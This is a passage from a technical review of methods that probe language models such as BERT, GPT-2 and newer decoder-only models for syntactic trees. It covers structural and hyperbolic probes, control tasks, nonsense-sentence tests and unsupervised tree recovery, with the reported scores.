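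If each relation has a single direction, the embedding can't be exactly Pythagorean when a relation repeats within a sentence, and the probe can get an edge wrong. In "big red cat", both adjectives would land on the same point, so the spanning tree would link "big" to "red" instead of linking both to "cat".

In "the cat hears a mouse", the spanning tree is correct despite the conflict, because each article is still closest to its own noun. This helps explain how a probe can align relations and keep its UUAS. It also means that a high UUAS does not prove an exact Pythagorean embedding.

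Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested whether sentence complexity changes how a relation is encoded. They compared "The book fascinates my teacher" with versions in which a relative clause, such as "that the boy reads", separates the subject from its verb. The words of the main clause stayed in nearly the same places in the probe's space. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) later applied the method to meaning instead of syntax.

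### A kernel probe

All these probes use distances that come from a linear map, and a model could encode trees in some other way. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tried several nonlinear distances without adding parameters. They used kernels, functions that measure the similarity of two vectors as if they had first been mapped into another space. The most successful was the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which gives this squared distance:

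d(i, j)² = 2 − 2 exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The constant σ sets the scale. For nearby points, the squared distance behaves much as it does in the linear probe, but for distant points it levels off and never exceeds 2.

With activations from the last layer of multilingual BERT, the kernel probe raised UUAS in all six languages tested. The score rose from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil, which had the largest gain. These scores are well below those of Hewitt and Manning, who used other treebanks and the best layers of English models. The correlation for all distances improved in three languages and fell in the other three, including English.

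White and colleagues concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. They noted that the RBF kernel resembles the formula for attention weights, which also takes the exponential of a similarity between transformed vectors. If the vectors all have length 1, the two formulas are almost the same.

However, the gain in UUAS does not establish this conclusion. For a given B, the kernel distance always increases with the linear distance, so both rank word pairs in the same order. A minimum spanning tree depends only on that order. A linear probe with the kernel probe's B would therefore recover the same trees and get the same rank correlations.

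The kernel changes how the probe is trained. A linear probe can incur a large loss on distant pairs, so it uses much of its capacity to fit them. The kernel probe cannot match long distances, and its distances barely respond to changes in B once two points are far apart. Training therefore mostly fits nearby words, which matter most for UUAS. White and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the uneven correlations. They also used regularization, which penalizes some choices of B and may have contributed to the gain.

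### A hyperbolic probe

Trees fit more easily into hyperbolic space than into flat space with the same number of dimensions. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces*, built a probe that maps each activation into a Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space whose points all lie within distance 1 of the center. A matrix P first reduces the activation to 64 dimensions. The probe then keeps the vector's direction but changes its length from r to tanh r, which is always less than 1. A second matrix Q transforms the points within the ball. In theory P alone would be enough, but the researchers found that adding Q made training more stable.

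The distance between two points x and y in the ball is

d(x, y) = arcosh(1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)))

The denominator shrinks near the edge of the ball, so a small step there covers a large hyperbolic distance. Chen and colleagues trained d² to match tree distance, using the same loss as the structural probe.

On the Penn Treebank, UUAS rose from 79.8% to 83.7% for layer 7 of BERT-base and from 81.7% to 85.9% for layer 16 of BERT-large. For BERT-large, the distance correlation also rose from 0.87 to 0.90. The more flexible probe did slightly worse on vectors that contain no trees. UUAS fell from 26.8% to 25.8% for ELMo embeddings without context and from 48.9% to 45.7% for a baseline containing only word order. If the probe were simply better at learning to parse, these scores should have risen too.

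The improvement was greatest for long sentences and for relations that tend to span many words. When the researchers varied the curvature of the space, scores peaked near the standard value of −1 and approached those of the structural probe as the space became flat. Unlike the RBF distance, hyperbolic distance depends on where the points lie as well as how far apart they are, so this probe can recover trees that no single linear map would produce.

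These results suggest that the flat probe misses some syntax in BERT, but they do not show that BERT's own geometry is hyperbolic. The activations are ordinary flat vectors, and the hyperbolic probe maps them into hyperbolic space. The experiment also does not directly test Sarkar's construction, which matches tree distance to unsquared hyperbolic distance.

### Scores for newer models

ELMo and BERT are now mainly of historical interest as language models. Most current ones are decoder-only (left-to-right) transformers, and this limits what a probe can find. Compare these sentences:

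- She knows the answer.
- She knows the answer is wrong.

In "She knows the answer", "answer" is the object of "knows", one edge away. In "She knows the answer is wrong", it is the subject of "is wrong", two edges from "knows". A decoder-only model has the same activations for "knows" and "answer" in both sentences, because it processes each word without seeing later ones. A probe that uses only these two vectors must therefore predict the same distance for both sentences, so it cannot be exactly right on both.

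The effect on the overall score is smaller than one might expect. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fitted 64-dimensional structural probes to five models, using the same treebank as Hewitt and Manning. These are the best scores on its development set:

| Model | Words that can affect an activation | UUAS (%) |
|---|---|---|
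| BERT-base | whole sentence | 81.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | whole sentence | 78.8 |
| ModernBERT-base | whole sentence | 76.2 |
| GPT-2-base | current and earlier words | 77.6 |
| GPT-J-6B | current and earlier words | 78.3 |

The two decoder-only models fall between the others. GPT-J-6B has about fifty times as many parameters as GPT-2-base but scores less than a point higher, so greater size did little to make the trees easier to read. Vigneaux and colleagues also probed a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) that other researchers had trained on sentences with shuffled words. Its best score was 9.3%, no better than the roughly 10% a random tree would get on sentences of this length.

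They then split the scores by type of relation. The probe was best at fixed expressions such as "up to" and at the auxiliary verbs in passives. It was worst at links between clauses, such as "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The treebank has about as many of these adverbial clauses as passive auxiliaries, so rarity does not explain the difference. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that accuracy also falls with the distance between words in the text and with the depth of nesting.

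*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) reports lower scores for more recent models. Chen and Chin fitted 64-dimensional structural probes to 13 decoder-only models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, UUAS ranged from 56% to 67% and the distance correlation from 0.65 to 0.76.

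These numbers do not mean that newer models represent syntax less well than GPT-2, because Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, whose informal text and annotation scheme differ from those of the *Wall Street Journal* trees. Scoring rules also affect the results. DepProbe's distance matrix reached 78% on the same web treebank with multilingual BERT, but that score includes punctuation, which most probing studies leave out. A fair comparison would require the same treebank, training procedure and scoring rules for every model.

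The best layer also varies. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) probed 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, 21 of them decoder-only. The best layer was usually in the first half of the network. In GPT-J-6B, Vigneaux and colleagues found the highest score after 8 of its 28 layers. In BERT-large, the highest score came after 15 of 24 layers.

Some researchers now use the structural probe to compare versions of a model. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) describes a way to supply Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B with syntactic structure. Probes fitted before and after the change showed that UUAS rose mainly in the lower and upper layers.

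Chen and Chin used their probes to look for structure that dependency distance does not capture. They wrote 1,000 sets of three questions like these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

The pronoun and the last verb are one edge apart in all three trees, but in all 13 models the predicted distance was typically larger in the second question than in the first, and smaller in the third. The extra word "to" might explain the increase, but the number of intervening words cannot explain the decrease, because the pronoun and verb are adjacent in both the first and third questions. The changes were modest, at most about 0.3 in either direction for a typical layer. Chen and Chin argue that the changes fit a theory in which certain clauses form tightly connected units. Whatever the explanation, the probe's distances vary with differences between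 clauses that its training target does not contain.

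## What a good probe score can hide

BERT-large's score of 82.5% shows that a linear map can recover most dependency edges from its activations, but not what information the map uses. The probe might have learned to parse from its training trees, with the activations supplying little more than the identity of each word. It might link words whose meanings go together, such as "drank" and "coffee", or words that are close together. Researchers have tested each of these explanations and checked whether models with higher probe scores do better on grammar tests.

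### Memorizing words

A probe can learn a lot from tens of thousands of parsed sentences. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that memorizes that "walk" is a verb. If the probe can identify each word from its activation, it can label most words correctly this way, even if the model doesn't represent word classes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorize by replacing the right answers with random ones. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. If "cat" drew the tag for adverbs, every "cat" in the data counted as an adverb. For dependency edges, each word drew one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. Syntax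 is no help with these control tasks, so a probe can do well only by recognizing each word and memorizing its answer. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, in percent:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
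| Part of speech | network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | network with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The network probe found 3.3 points more of the real edges than the bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, but it learned the random edges even better. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech (accuracy on real tags minus accuracy on random ones) from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points.

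Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorized its answers. Accuracy on the control task also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a part-of-speech control task fell substantially when a randomly initialized model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy partly reflects how easily a probe can read a word's identity from the activations.

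Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between finding structure and learning the task. In their view, a probe estimates mutual information, the amount by which an activation R reduces uncertainty about a linguistic label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The mutual information between T and the activation R is H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Each probe gives a lower bound on this mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound. Researchers should therefore use the most accurate probe they can find, however complex it is.

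Pimentel and colleagues also proved that, on this view, BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's syntax as the sentence itself, as long as different inputs always produce different activations. Measuring that information therefore cannot distinguish a model that has computed the tree from one that has only kept the words. They instead measured how much information BERT adds beyond the identity of each word. For dependency labels, they estimated that it adds at most 12% in any of the 11 languages they tested. For parts of speech, they found an improvement in only five of those languages.

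The advice to use the most accurate probe does not suit the structural probe, because linearity is part of the hypothesis it tests. Memorization cannot easily explain the 23-point gap between BERT-large and the untrained network, because the untrained network received ordinary word embeddings, which a probe could also memorize.

### A parser of the same size

A probe's score also depends on its training objective. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, compared the structural probe with a simple parser that used the same distance formula and a matrix B of the same size. The structural probe's objective is to get every distance right. The parser's loss is

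length of the true tree − length of the minimum spanning tree

where a tree's length is the sum of the predicted distances along its edges. The loss is zero when the two trees match.

With the invented distances for "cats often hear mice" from the previous section, the true tree has length 0.8 + 1.1 + 1.2 = 3.1. It is also the minimum spanning tree, so the loss is zero even though all six distances are slightly wrong. If "cats" and "often" were 1.0 apart instead of 1.9, the minimum spanning tree would have length 2.9 and the loss would be 0.2.

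The researchers fitted both methods to the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of them, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, but the structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. When the researchers recalculated the correlations using distances within the recovered trees, the average difference between the methods fell to just 0.0006.

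A structural probe's UUAS can understate how much of the tree a linear map can recover. A high UUAS is also weak evidence about the overall layout, because the parser only has to place linked words near each other and other words farther apart. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS because parsing researchers already understand it well. But the geometric claim is about every pair of words, so the distance correlation tests it more directly.

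One of their reviewers objected that building the tree into the objective makes it impossible to tell whether the probe discovered trees by itself. They replied that the structural probe is also trained on the same trees, converted into distances.

### Sentences without meaning

A probe that links "drank" to "coffee" may be using meaning instead of syntax. To remove this cue, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, created nonsense sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They made 1,361 different words by adding regular English endings to made-up words that look like English, and substituted them for words of the same grammatical form in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank. For example, "the cat hears a mouse" might become "the spleck drines a fusk", which has the same tree.

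Probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa were trained on ordinary sentences and tested on both the ordinary and nonsense versions. With the parser-style probe, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points on the nonsense. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word's general-purpose vector and its position.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell compared its distance correlation with that of a baseline that ignores the words and gives all sentences of the same length the same tree, built from the most common edges in the training data. BERT beat this baseline by only 0.078 on ordinary sentences and 0.037 on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 from simply linking each word to the next.

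The fixed trees do well partly because short sentences have few possible structures. Five words can form only 125 trees without directions or labels, and some are much more common than others. With directions and 36 possible labels, there are more than a billion.

The drop might reflect a weakness in the probes rather than in the model, because the probes were trained only on ordinary sentences. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell therefore did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense sentences, but they did not have enough made-up words for that. The made-up words were also unfamiliar to the language models.

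In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) avoided unfamiliar words by making nonsense sentences out of real words. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with a word that appeared elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its dependents. Language-specific rules then fixed details, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaced "apple". Human judges rated 78% of the resulting English sentences as grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method.

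Scores fell much less on these sentences. With multilingual BERT, DepProbe found the correct head for 74.2% of words in ordinary English and 70.4% in the nonsense version. Across five languages, the drop ranged from 3.2 to 7.3 points. With mGPT, a left-to-right model, it ranged from 5.4 to 12.6.

These results suggest that meaning contributes to probe scores but does not account for most of them. The drops in the two studies are not directly comparable because the models, probes and measures differ. The gentler substitution also tends to put nouns that often serve as subjects in subject positions, so a probe can still use what it has learned about individual words.

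### A preference for nearby words

Almost half of all dependency edges join neighbouring words, so a probe can score well by favouring short links. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested this in 2025. They trained structural and polar probes on activations from BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ordinary web text, then checked whether the probes linked subjects to their verbs in 80,000 sentences generated from templates.

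Adverbs separated the subject from its verb without adding another noun, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy also generally fell with depth when the distance between subject and verb stayed the same, as in "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves".

A single prepositional phrase caused even more trouble. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the verb's subject is "mouse", but "cat" is next to the verb. The polar probe tended to link the verb to both nouns and miss the edge between "by" and "cat", and it produced more wrong parses than correct ones. The problem was somewhat smaller with BERT's activations.

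The probe made more errors when both nouns were singular or both were plural. Earlier studies had found that a matching noun makes language models more confident about the verb form. Matching nouns can therefore make the model's prediction easier and the probe's task harder, so an error by the probe does not imply that the model has misparsed the sentence.

How predictable the words were had little effect on accuracy, which fits the small drops Arps and colleagues found. Both probes also recovered far more edges than a word-distance baseline. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the bias may come from the training data, in which adjacent pairs are the most common. The models might also represent syntax nonlinearly, or represent some of it wrongly.

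Vigneaux and colleagues used their scores for individual relations to measure the effect of distance in ordinary text. In BERT-base, they fitted this formula to 42 relations, giving more weight to common ones:

score ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × mean log distance + 0.163 × spread of log distance − 0.082 × diversity of heads

The score is the share of a relation's edges that the probe recovers, and the spread is a standard deviation. The formula accounts for 74% of the variation in score between relations. With natural logarithms, doubling every distance in a relation lowers its predicted score by about 17 percentage points. For the other four models, the coefficients had the same signs and the formula accounted for 61% to 75% of the variation.

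The last term measures how varied a relation's head words are, counting words with similar embeddings as partly the same. Relations with more varied heads had lower scores. A fully abstract representation of a relation would not depend on which words fill it, so Vigneaux and colleagues interpret this effect as a limit on abstraction in the models.

Distance affects some relations more than others. The relation that links "think" to "needs" in "I think he needs cookies" can span many words, but its score hardly changed with distance. Scores for negation and auxiliary verbs fell steadily with the logarithm of the distance.

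The effect of distance disappeared in the RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences, but this is a weak control because the probe recovered almost nothing from that model. The low score does show that the probe cannot produce a chain of neighbours from just any activations, since such a chain would have scored far higher.

A more direct test compares the recovered trees with both the true trees and such a chain. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) does this for models trained on audio. By the end of training, the trees recovered from every speech-trained model matched the true trees better than they matched the chain. The trees recovered from a model trained on sounds other than speech matched the chain better.

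### Probe scores and grammar tests

If probes measure a model's knowledge of syntax, we might expect models with higher probe scores to do better on grammar tests. Agarwal and colleagues, including Manning, a co-inventor of the structural probe, looked for this relationship in 32 models. Their grammar test was BLiMP, which has 67,000 pairs of English sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

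Probe scores had no significant relationship with BLiMP scores overall. The structural probe's UUAS on the grammatical sentences accounted for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP scores (p = 0.12). A probe trained to pick out each word's head accounted for none of it.

The researchers then examined 13 grammatical phenomena separately. The structural probe's score was significantly related only to whether a model matched words like "himself" to the right noun. Even this relationship may be a coincidence, because a control probe, trained to reproduce similarities between words regardless of context, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms although it had learned nothing about syntax.

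They also checked, for each pair in four difficult sets, whether the probe found the edge that mattered for the grammatical choice and whether the model chose correctly. In three of the sets, the two results disagreed about 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two unrelated coin tosses would.

These results weaken the case for using a probe score as a measure of grammatical ability, but they do not show that models ignore trees. Two models might both represent enough syntax to pass, but one in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. The probe may also fail on the sentences that make agreement tests hard. If a noun next to the verb misleads the probe but not the model, their results will disagree even if the model uses a tree. Altering activations would test more directly whether the model uses one, but Agarwal and colleagues did not do this. BLiMP also covers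 only a limited part of English syntax, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in these models.

Other probes can agree more closely with a model's behaviour. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) describes probes that score how grammatical a sentence is, without recovering a tree. Their accuracy at choosing the better sentence in a pair ranged from 13.4 percentage points below that of the model's own probabilities to 6.9 points above it. The probes did worse than the probabilities in small models, but the gap shrank with model size and reversed in some larger models. The information needed for a grammatical judgment can therefore be easy to read from a model's activations even when a dependency probe's score is a poor guide to the model's behaviour.

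### What remains of the original claim

BERT's activations do contain information about which words depend on each other, beyond what adjacency provides. Only 48.9% of the true edges in Hewitt and Manning's test joined neighbouring words. The probe found 82.5% of all true edges, so even if it found every edge between neighbours, it also found about two-thirds of the others. Many of those edges are still short, and the scores for links between clauses are much lower than the average.

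Probes can also recover most of this information from nonsensical sentences. In experiments by Arps and colleagues, DepProbe kept between 79% and 96% of its accuracy at finding heads, depending on the model and language. With made-up words, BERT still had a large lead of 20.4 UUAS points over the baseline without context.

The evidence for a tree-like layout of the whole sentence is weaker. The structural probe reaches a distance correlation of 0.86 on BERT-large, but a baseline that simply links neighbouring words in a chain reaches 0.58, and an untrained network reaches 0.73. On Jabberwocky sentences, BERT beat a baseline that uses one fixed tree for each sentence length by only 0.037. A probe trained on such sentences might do better, so this figure may understate how much of the layout BERT represents.

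## Recovering a tree without annotated parses

The probes described so far all learned from sentences with known parse trees, so part of the structure they recover may come from that training. Other methods build a tree directly from a model's activations, attention weights or answers. They use annotated trees mainly to score the result, although several also use them to choose settings, such as which layer to examine.

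Most of these methods recover constituency trees, which researchers score with F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of phrases in the recovered tree that also occur in the reference tree, and R is the share of phrases in the reference tree that the method recovers. The methods usually produce binary trees, which split every phrase in two, so they cannot reach 100% on a treebank where some phrases have three or more parts.

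A method that always returns a tree will get some phrases right by luck, and in English a simple rule does fairly well. English tends to put the main word of a phrase first, as in "eat food" and "to Canada", so its trees lean to the right. A right-branching tree splits off one word at a time from the left:

- right-branching: [the [cat [hears mice]]]
- correct: [[the cat] [hears mice]]

On the standard test sentences of the Penn Treebank, right-branching trees have an F1 of about 40%, compared with 9% for left-branching ones.

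### Tree projections

If a network builds the vector for a phrase only from the vectors of its parts, the words around the phrase cannot affect that vector. *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to look for a tree in a transformer encoder, the part of a transformer that turns an input sentence into vectors.

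For every span p (a run of consecutive words) in a sentence, they compute two vectors. The first, v, is the sum of the activations of the words in p when the encoder processes the whole sentence. The second, ṽ, is the same sum when a mask stops those words from attending to anything outside p. The difference between the two is the cosine distance

d(p) = 1 − cos(v, ṽ)

A small distance means that the context hardly changes the span's vector. These distances fill a chart, a table with one entry for every span, much like the one that the inside algorithm fills with probabilities. Here are some invented entries for "the cat hears mice":

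| Span | Distance |
|---|---|
| the | 0.30 |
| mice | 0.20 |
| the cat | 0.05 |
| cat hears | 0.30 |
| hears mice | 0.10 |
| the cat hears | 0.25 |
| cat hears mice | 0.20 |

To find a tree, the procedure tries every way of splitting the sentence in two and adds the distances of the two parts:

- the | cat hears mice: 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50
- the cat | hears mice: 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15
- the cat hears | mice: 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45

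It keeps the split with the lowest sum and repeats the process on each part until only single words remain. Here the result is [[the cat] [hears mice]]. This greedy search can miss the best tree for a longer sentence, but it is fast.

The tree score measures how much better the recovered tree fits than an average one:

tree score = (average total distance over all binary trees) − (total distance of the recovered tree)

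Four words have five possible binary trees. The single words and the whole sentence occur in all five, so only the other spans matter. Their distances add up to 0.15 in the recovered tree and 0.36 on average, which gives a score of 0.21. Murty and colleagues average this score over many sentences. They subtract the recovered tree's total from the average because an encoder that ignored context completely would have a distance of 0 for every span, so every tree would fit it perfectly. The subtraction gives such an encoder a score of 0.

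The total distance also limits how far the encoder can be from a true bottom-up network. A large enough bottom-up network could output exactly ṽ for every phrase in the tree, and its total error in imitating the encoder would then equal the tree's total distance. The best such network therefore has at most this error. The proof requires the mask to apply from the first layer, but in the experiments, letting words attend to the whole sentence up to a certain layer often produced much better trees. The researchers chose that layer using reference trees, so the method still used some annotation.

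### Tree scores during training

Murty and colleagues trained eight small transformers, with encoders of two, four or six layers, on three datasets. One group learned to translate artificial English sentences into logical formulas (COGS), another to carry out nested operations on lists, such as reversing and repeating them (M-PCFGSET), and the third to translate questions about US geography into formal queries (GeoQuery).

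The tree score rose over training in seven of the eight encoders. On COGS and M-PCFGSET, the recovered trees also moved closer to the reference trees. At different stages of the encoders' training, the researchers trained a supervised probe to output the parse for comparison. Its scores levelled off early, after about 4,000 steps on COGS, while the tree projections kept improving.

The final trees were less impressive when compared with simple baselines. These are F1 scores in percent for the best version of the encoder on each dataset:

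| Method | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projection | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random binary tree | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

Tree projections beat random trees on all three datasets. They beat right-branching trees only slightly on COGS and did much worse than them on the other two datasets. An encoder can therefore become more tree-like without following the tree a linguist or programmer would draw.

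The recovered trees reflect how information moves through the encoder. The researchers measured how much a word's activation changed when they added noise to the input vector of another word. In six of the eight encoders, the change was usually larger when the other word was in the same recovered phrase than when it was equally distant but outside the phrase. With phrases from random trees, the two changes were about the same.

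They also tested whether tree-likeness predicts compositional generalization, the ability to handle familiar parts in new combinations. They trained the four-layer encoder five times each on COGS and GeoQuery, saving many versions during training. Across these versions, both the tree score and the F1 of the trees correlated more strongly with accuracy on new combinations than ordinary test accuracy did. They left out M-PCFGSET because ordinary accuracy already predicted generalization perfectly there. These measures might help choose between versions with similar test accuracy, but the correlations do not show that tree-like computation causes better generalization, since many properties of a network change together as it trains.

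These networks were trained on correct formulas or answers, which may have encouraged them to build meanings phrase by phrase. When the researchers instead trained encoders to fill in hidden words, as BERT does, the tree score rose for only some encoders, and none of the recovered trees became more like the reference trees. Both datasets in this test were tiny by language-modelling standards (GeoQuery has 434 training examples), so the result may not apply to large language models.

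### Perturbed masking

BERT's training task offers another way to measure how words are connected. In *Perturbed Masking* (2020), Wu, Chen and colleagues hide a word i and record the vector that BERT computes in its place. They then hide a second word j as well and record how far the vector for i moves:

impact of j on i = ‖(vector at i with i hidden) − (vector at i with i and j hidden)‖

In "the cat hears mice", for example, hiding "the" might change BERT's vector for a hidden "cat" much more than its vector for a hidden "mice". Measuring this change for every pair of words gives a table of impacts. To recover a constituency tree, the researchers split the sentence where the average impact is high within each part and low between the parts, then split each part the same way.

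On the Penn Treebank test set, this had an F1 of 42.1%, only 2.3 points above right-branching trees. The two methods found quite different phrases, though. The table gives the F1 for all phrases and the percentage of each type found:

| Method | All phrases (F1) | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Subordinate clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed masking | 42.1 | 44.6 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
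| Right-branching | 39.8 | 25.0 | 71.8 | 42.4 | 68.8 |

Every phrase in a right-branching tree ends with the last word of the sentence. This matches most verb phrases and subordinate clauses but misses most noun phrases. Perturbed masking finds many phrases that end earlier, so BERT's trees differ from right-branching trees in many places. The splitting procedure slightly favours right-branching trees, but removing this bias lowered F1 by only 0.9 points.

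Wu and colleagues also recovered dependency trees from the same impacts. On a treebank of 1,000 English sentences, UUAS was 52.1%, compared with 39.9% for a baseline that links each word to the next. On a stricter score that also requires the correct direction for each edge, BERT scored 41.7% and a BERT with random weights scored 10.2%, so most of this structure came from training. All the methods were given the correct root of each sentence, which may have raised the scores slightly.

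Their reviewers pointed out that the trees were barely better than simple baselines. The researchers replied that the method doesn't push its trees towards any particular annotation scheme. In BERT's tree for "It closed on Sunday", for instance, the head of "on Sunday" is "on", whereas in the treebank it is "Sunday", and linguists have defended both choices.

The researchers checked whether BERT's trees were useful in their own right by giving them to a network that classifies opinions in reviews. The network's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of its accuracy with a conventional parser's trees. But this is a weak test, because simple chains were only 1.6 points worse than BERT's trees on laptop reviews and 0.4 points worse on restaurant reviews.

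### Parsing from attention

Attention weights are another possible source of trees. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020) noticed that words in the same phrase often have similar lists of weights. They measured the difference between the lists of each pair of neighbouring words and split the sentence at the largest difference, then split each part in the same way. If the differences in "the cat hears mice" were 0.2 for the–cat, 0.7 for cat–hears and 0.4 for hears–mice, the first split would fall between "cat" and "hears", which gives the correct tree.

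This requires no training, but someone must choose an attention head. A model can have hundreds, and most do not produce good trees. Kim and colleagues used annotated sentences to choose the best combination of a distance measure and a head, or the average of a layer's heads. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) object in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* that this makes the method only partly unsupervised. They also cite a finding that a conventional parser trained on a small number of annotated sentences can outperform all the unsupervised methods by a wide margin.

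Li and colleagues instead rank heads by how well their attention patterns fit any tree. Rewarding only similarity within phrases fails because a head that gives every word the same attention weights ranks highest. If the ranking also rewards differences between phrases, the highest-ranked heads are those that make each word attend only to itself or its neighbour. The researchers balanced the two criteria by giving longer spans more weight, then combined the trees from the highest-ranked heads. The results matched those of earlier methods that used annotation to choose one head or layer, but did not match those of methods that used it to choose a group of the best heads.

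Individual attention heads give only weak evidence that a model represents constituency trees. *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?* (2021) reports that even the best heads in BERT and RoBERTa score only slightly higher than right-branching trees, and concludes that the heads learn only part of constituency grammar. A model could still represent a tree across many heads, or in its activations, even if no single attention pattern resembles one.

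### Trees from deleted words

Linguists often identify phrases by changing a sentence and judging the result. For example, if a pronoun can replace a string of words, those words are probably a phrase. Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020), in *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, automated such tests with a neural network that judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and reached an F1 of 62.8% on the Penn Treebank. This is far above the right-branching baseline, but they alternated between improving the trees and improving the network, so the score does not measure what the network had learned before that process began.

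Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, designed a test for people and language models that does not mention grammar. They describe a man called John, who shortens "She had an idea" to "she had", and ask what he would say for "We put some orders together". The answer "We put together" deletes a phrase, "some orders", but "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not a phrase. The example fits both answers, because John might be deleting a phrase or just the last two words.

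Both people and ChatGPT (an early version, based on GPT-3.5) deleted complete phrases much more often than chance. In one set of English sentences, people did so 93% of the time and ChatGPT 87%. In Chinese sentences with the same structure and word order, people did so 97% of the time and ChatGPT 43%. Word meanings and positions alone did not explain the tendency to delete complete phrases. A small recurrent network given both, but with no prior training on language, needed about 50 examples to match people and ChatGPT on the basic task.

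To recover a tree, the researchers paired each test sentence with many different examples, which led participants to delete different parts of it. They illustrate the method with 1,000 imaginary responses to "John found the cat":

| Deleted words | Responses |
|---|---|
| the cat | 530 |
| found the cat | 440 |
| John found | 30 |

The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings as phrases, so it explains 97% of the responses. The tree [[John found] [the cat]] contains the first and third, and explains only 56%. A search over all binary trees finds the one that explains the most responses. For both people and ChatGPT, the best trees explained about 80% of the deletions and resembled the treebank's trees significantly more than chance would predict, though chance is an easier baseline to beat than right-branching trees.

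A tree recovered in this way describes a pattern across many separate answers, but not necessarily anything the model computes for a single sentence. A comment on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a post about the version of the study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, makes a related objection. Each answer requires the model to pick out only one phrase, and the model might pick it out because its words often occur together or form a unit of meaning, without representing the whole nested tree.

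Some results count against the simplest version of this explanation. ChatGPT still favoured complete phrases in grammatical nonsense sentences, where meaning is little help. The choice of phrase also depended on the surrounding structure. After an example that deleted a noun phrase directly inside a verb phrase, participants could delete either "the future" or the larger phrase "for the future" from a new sentence. In English, people and ChatGPT tended to delete the larger phrase, which was directly inside the verb phrase, like the noun phrase in the example. In Chinese, both slightly favoured deleting another noun phrase. This suggests sensitivity to more than one level of nesting, but not necessarily to a complete tree.

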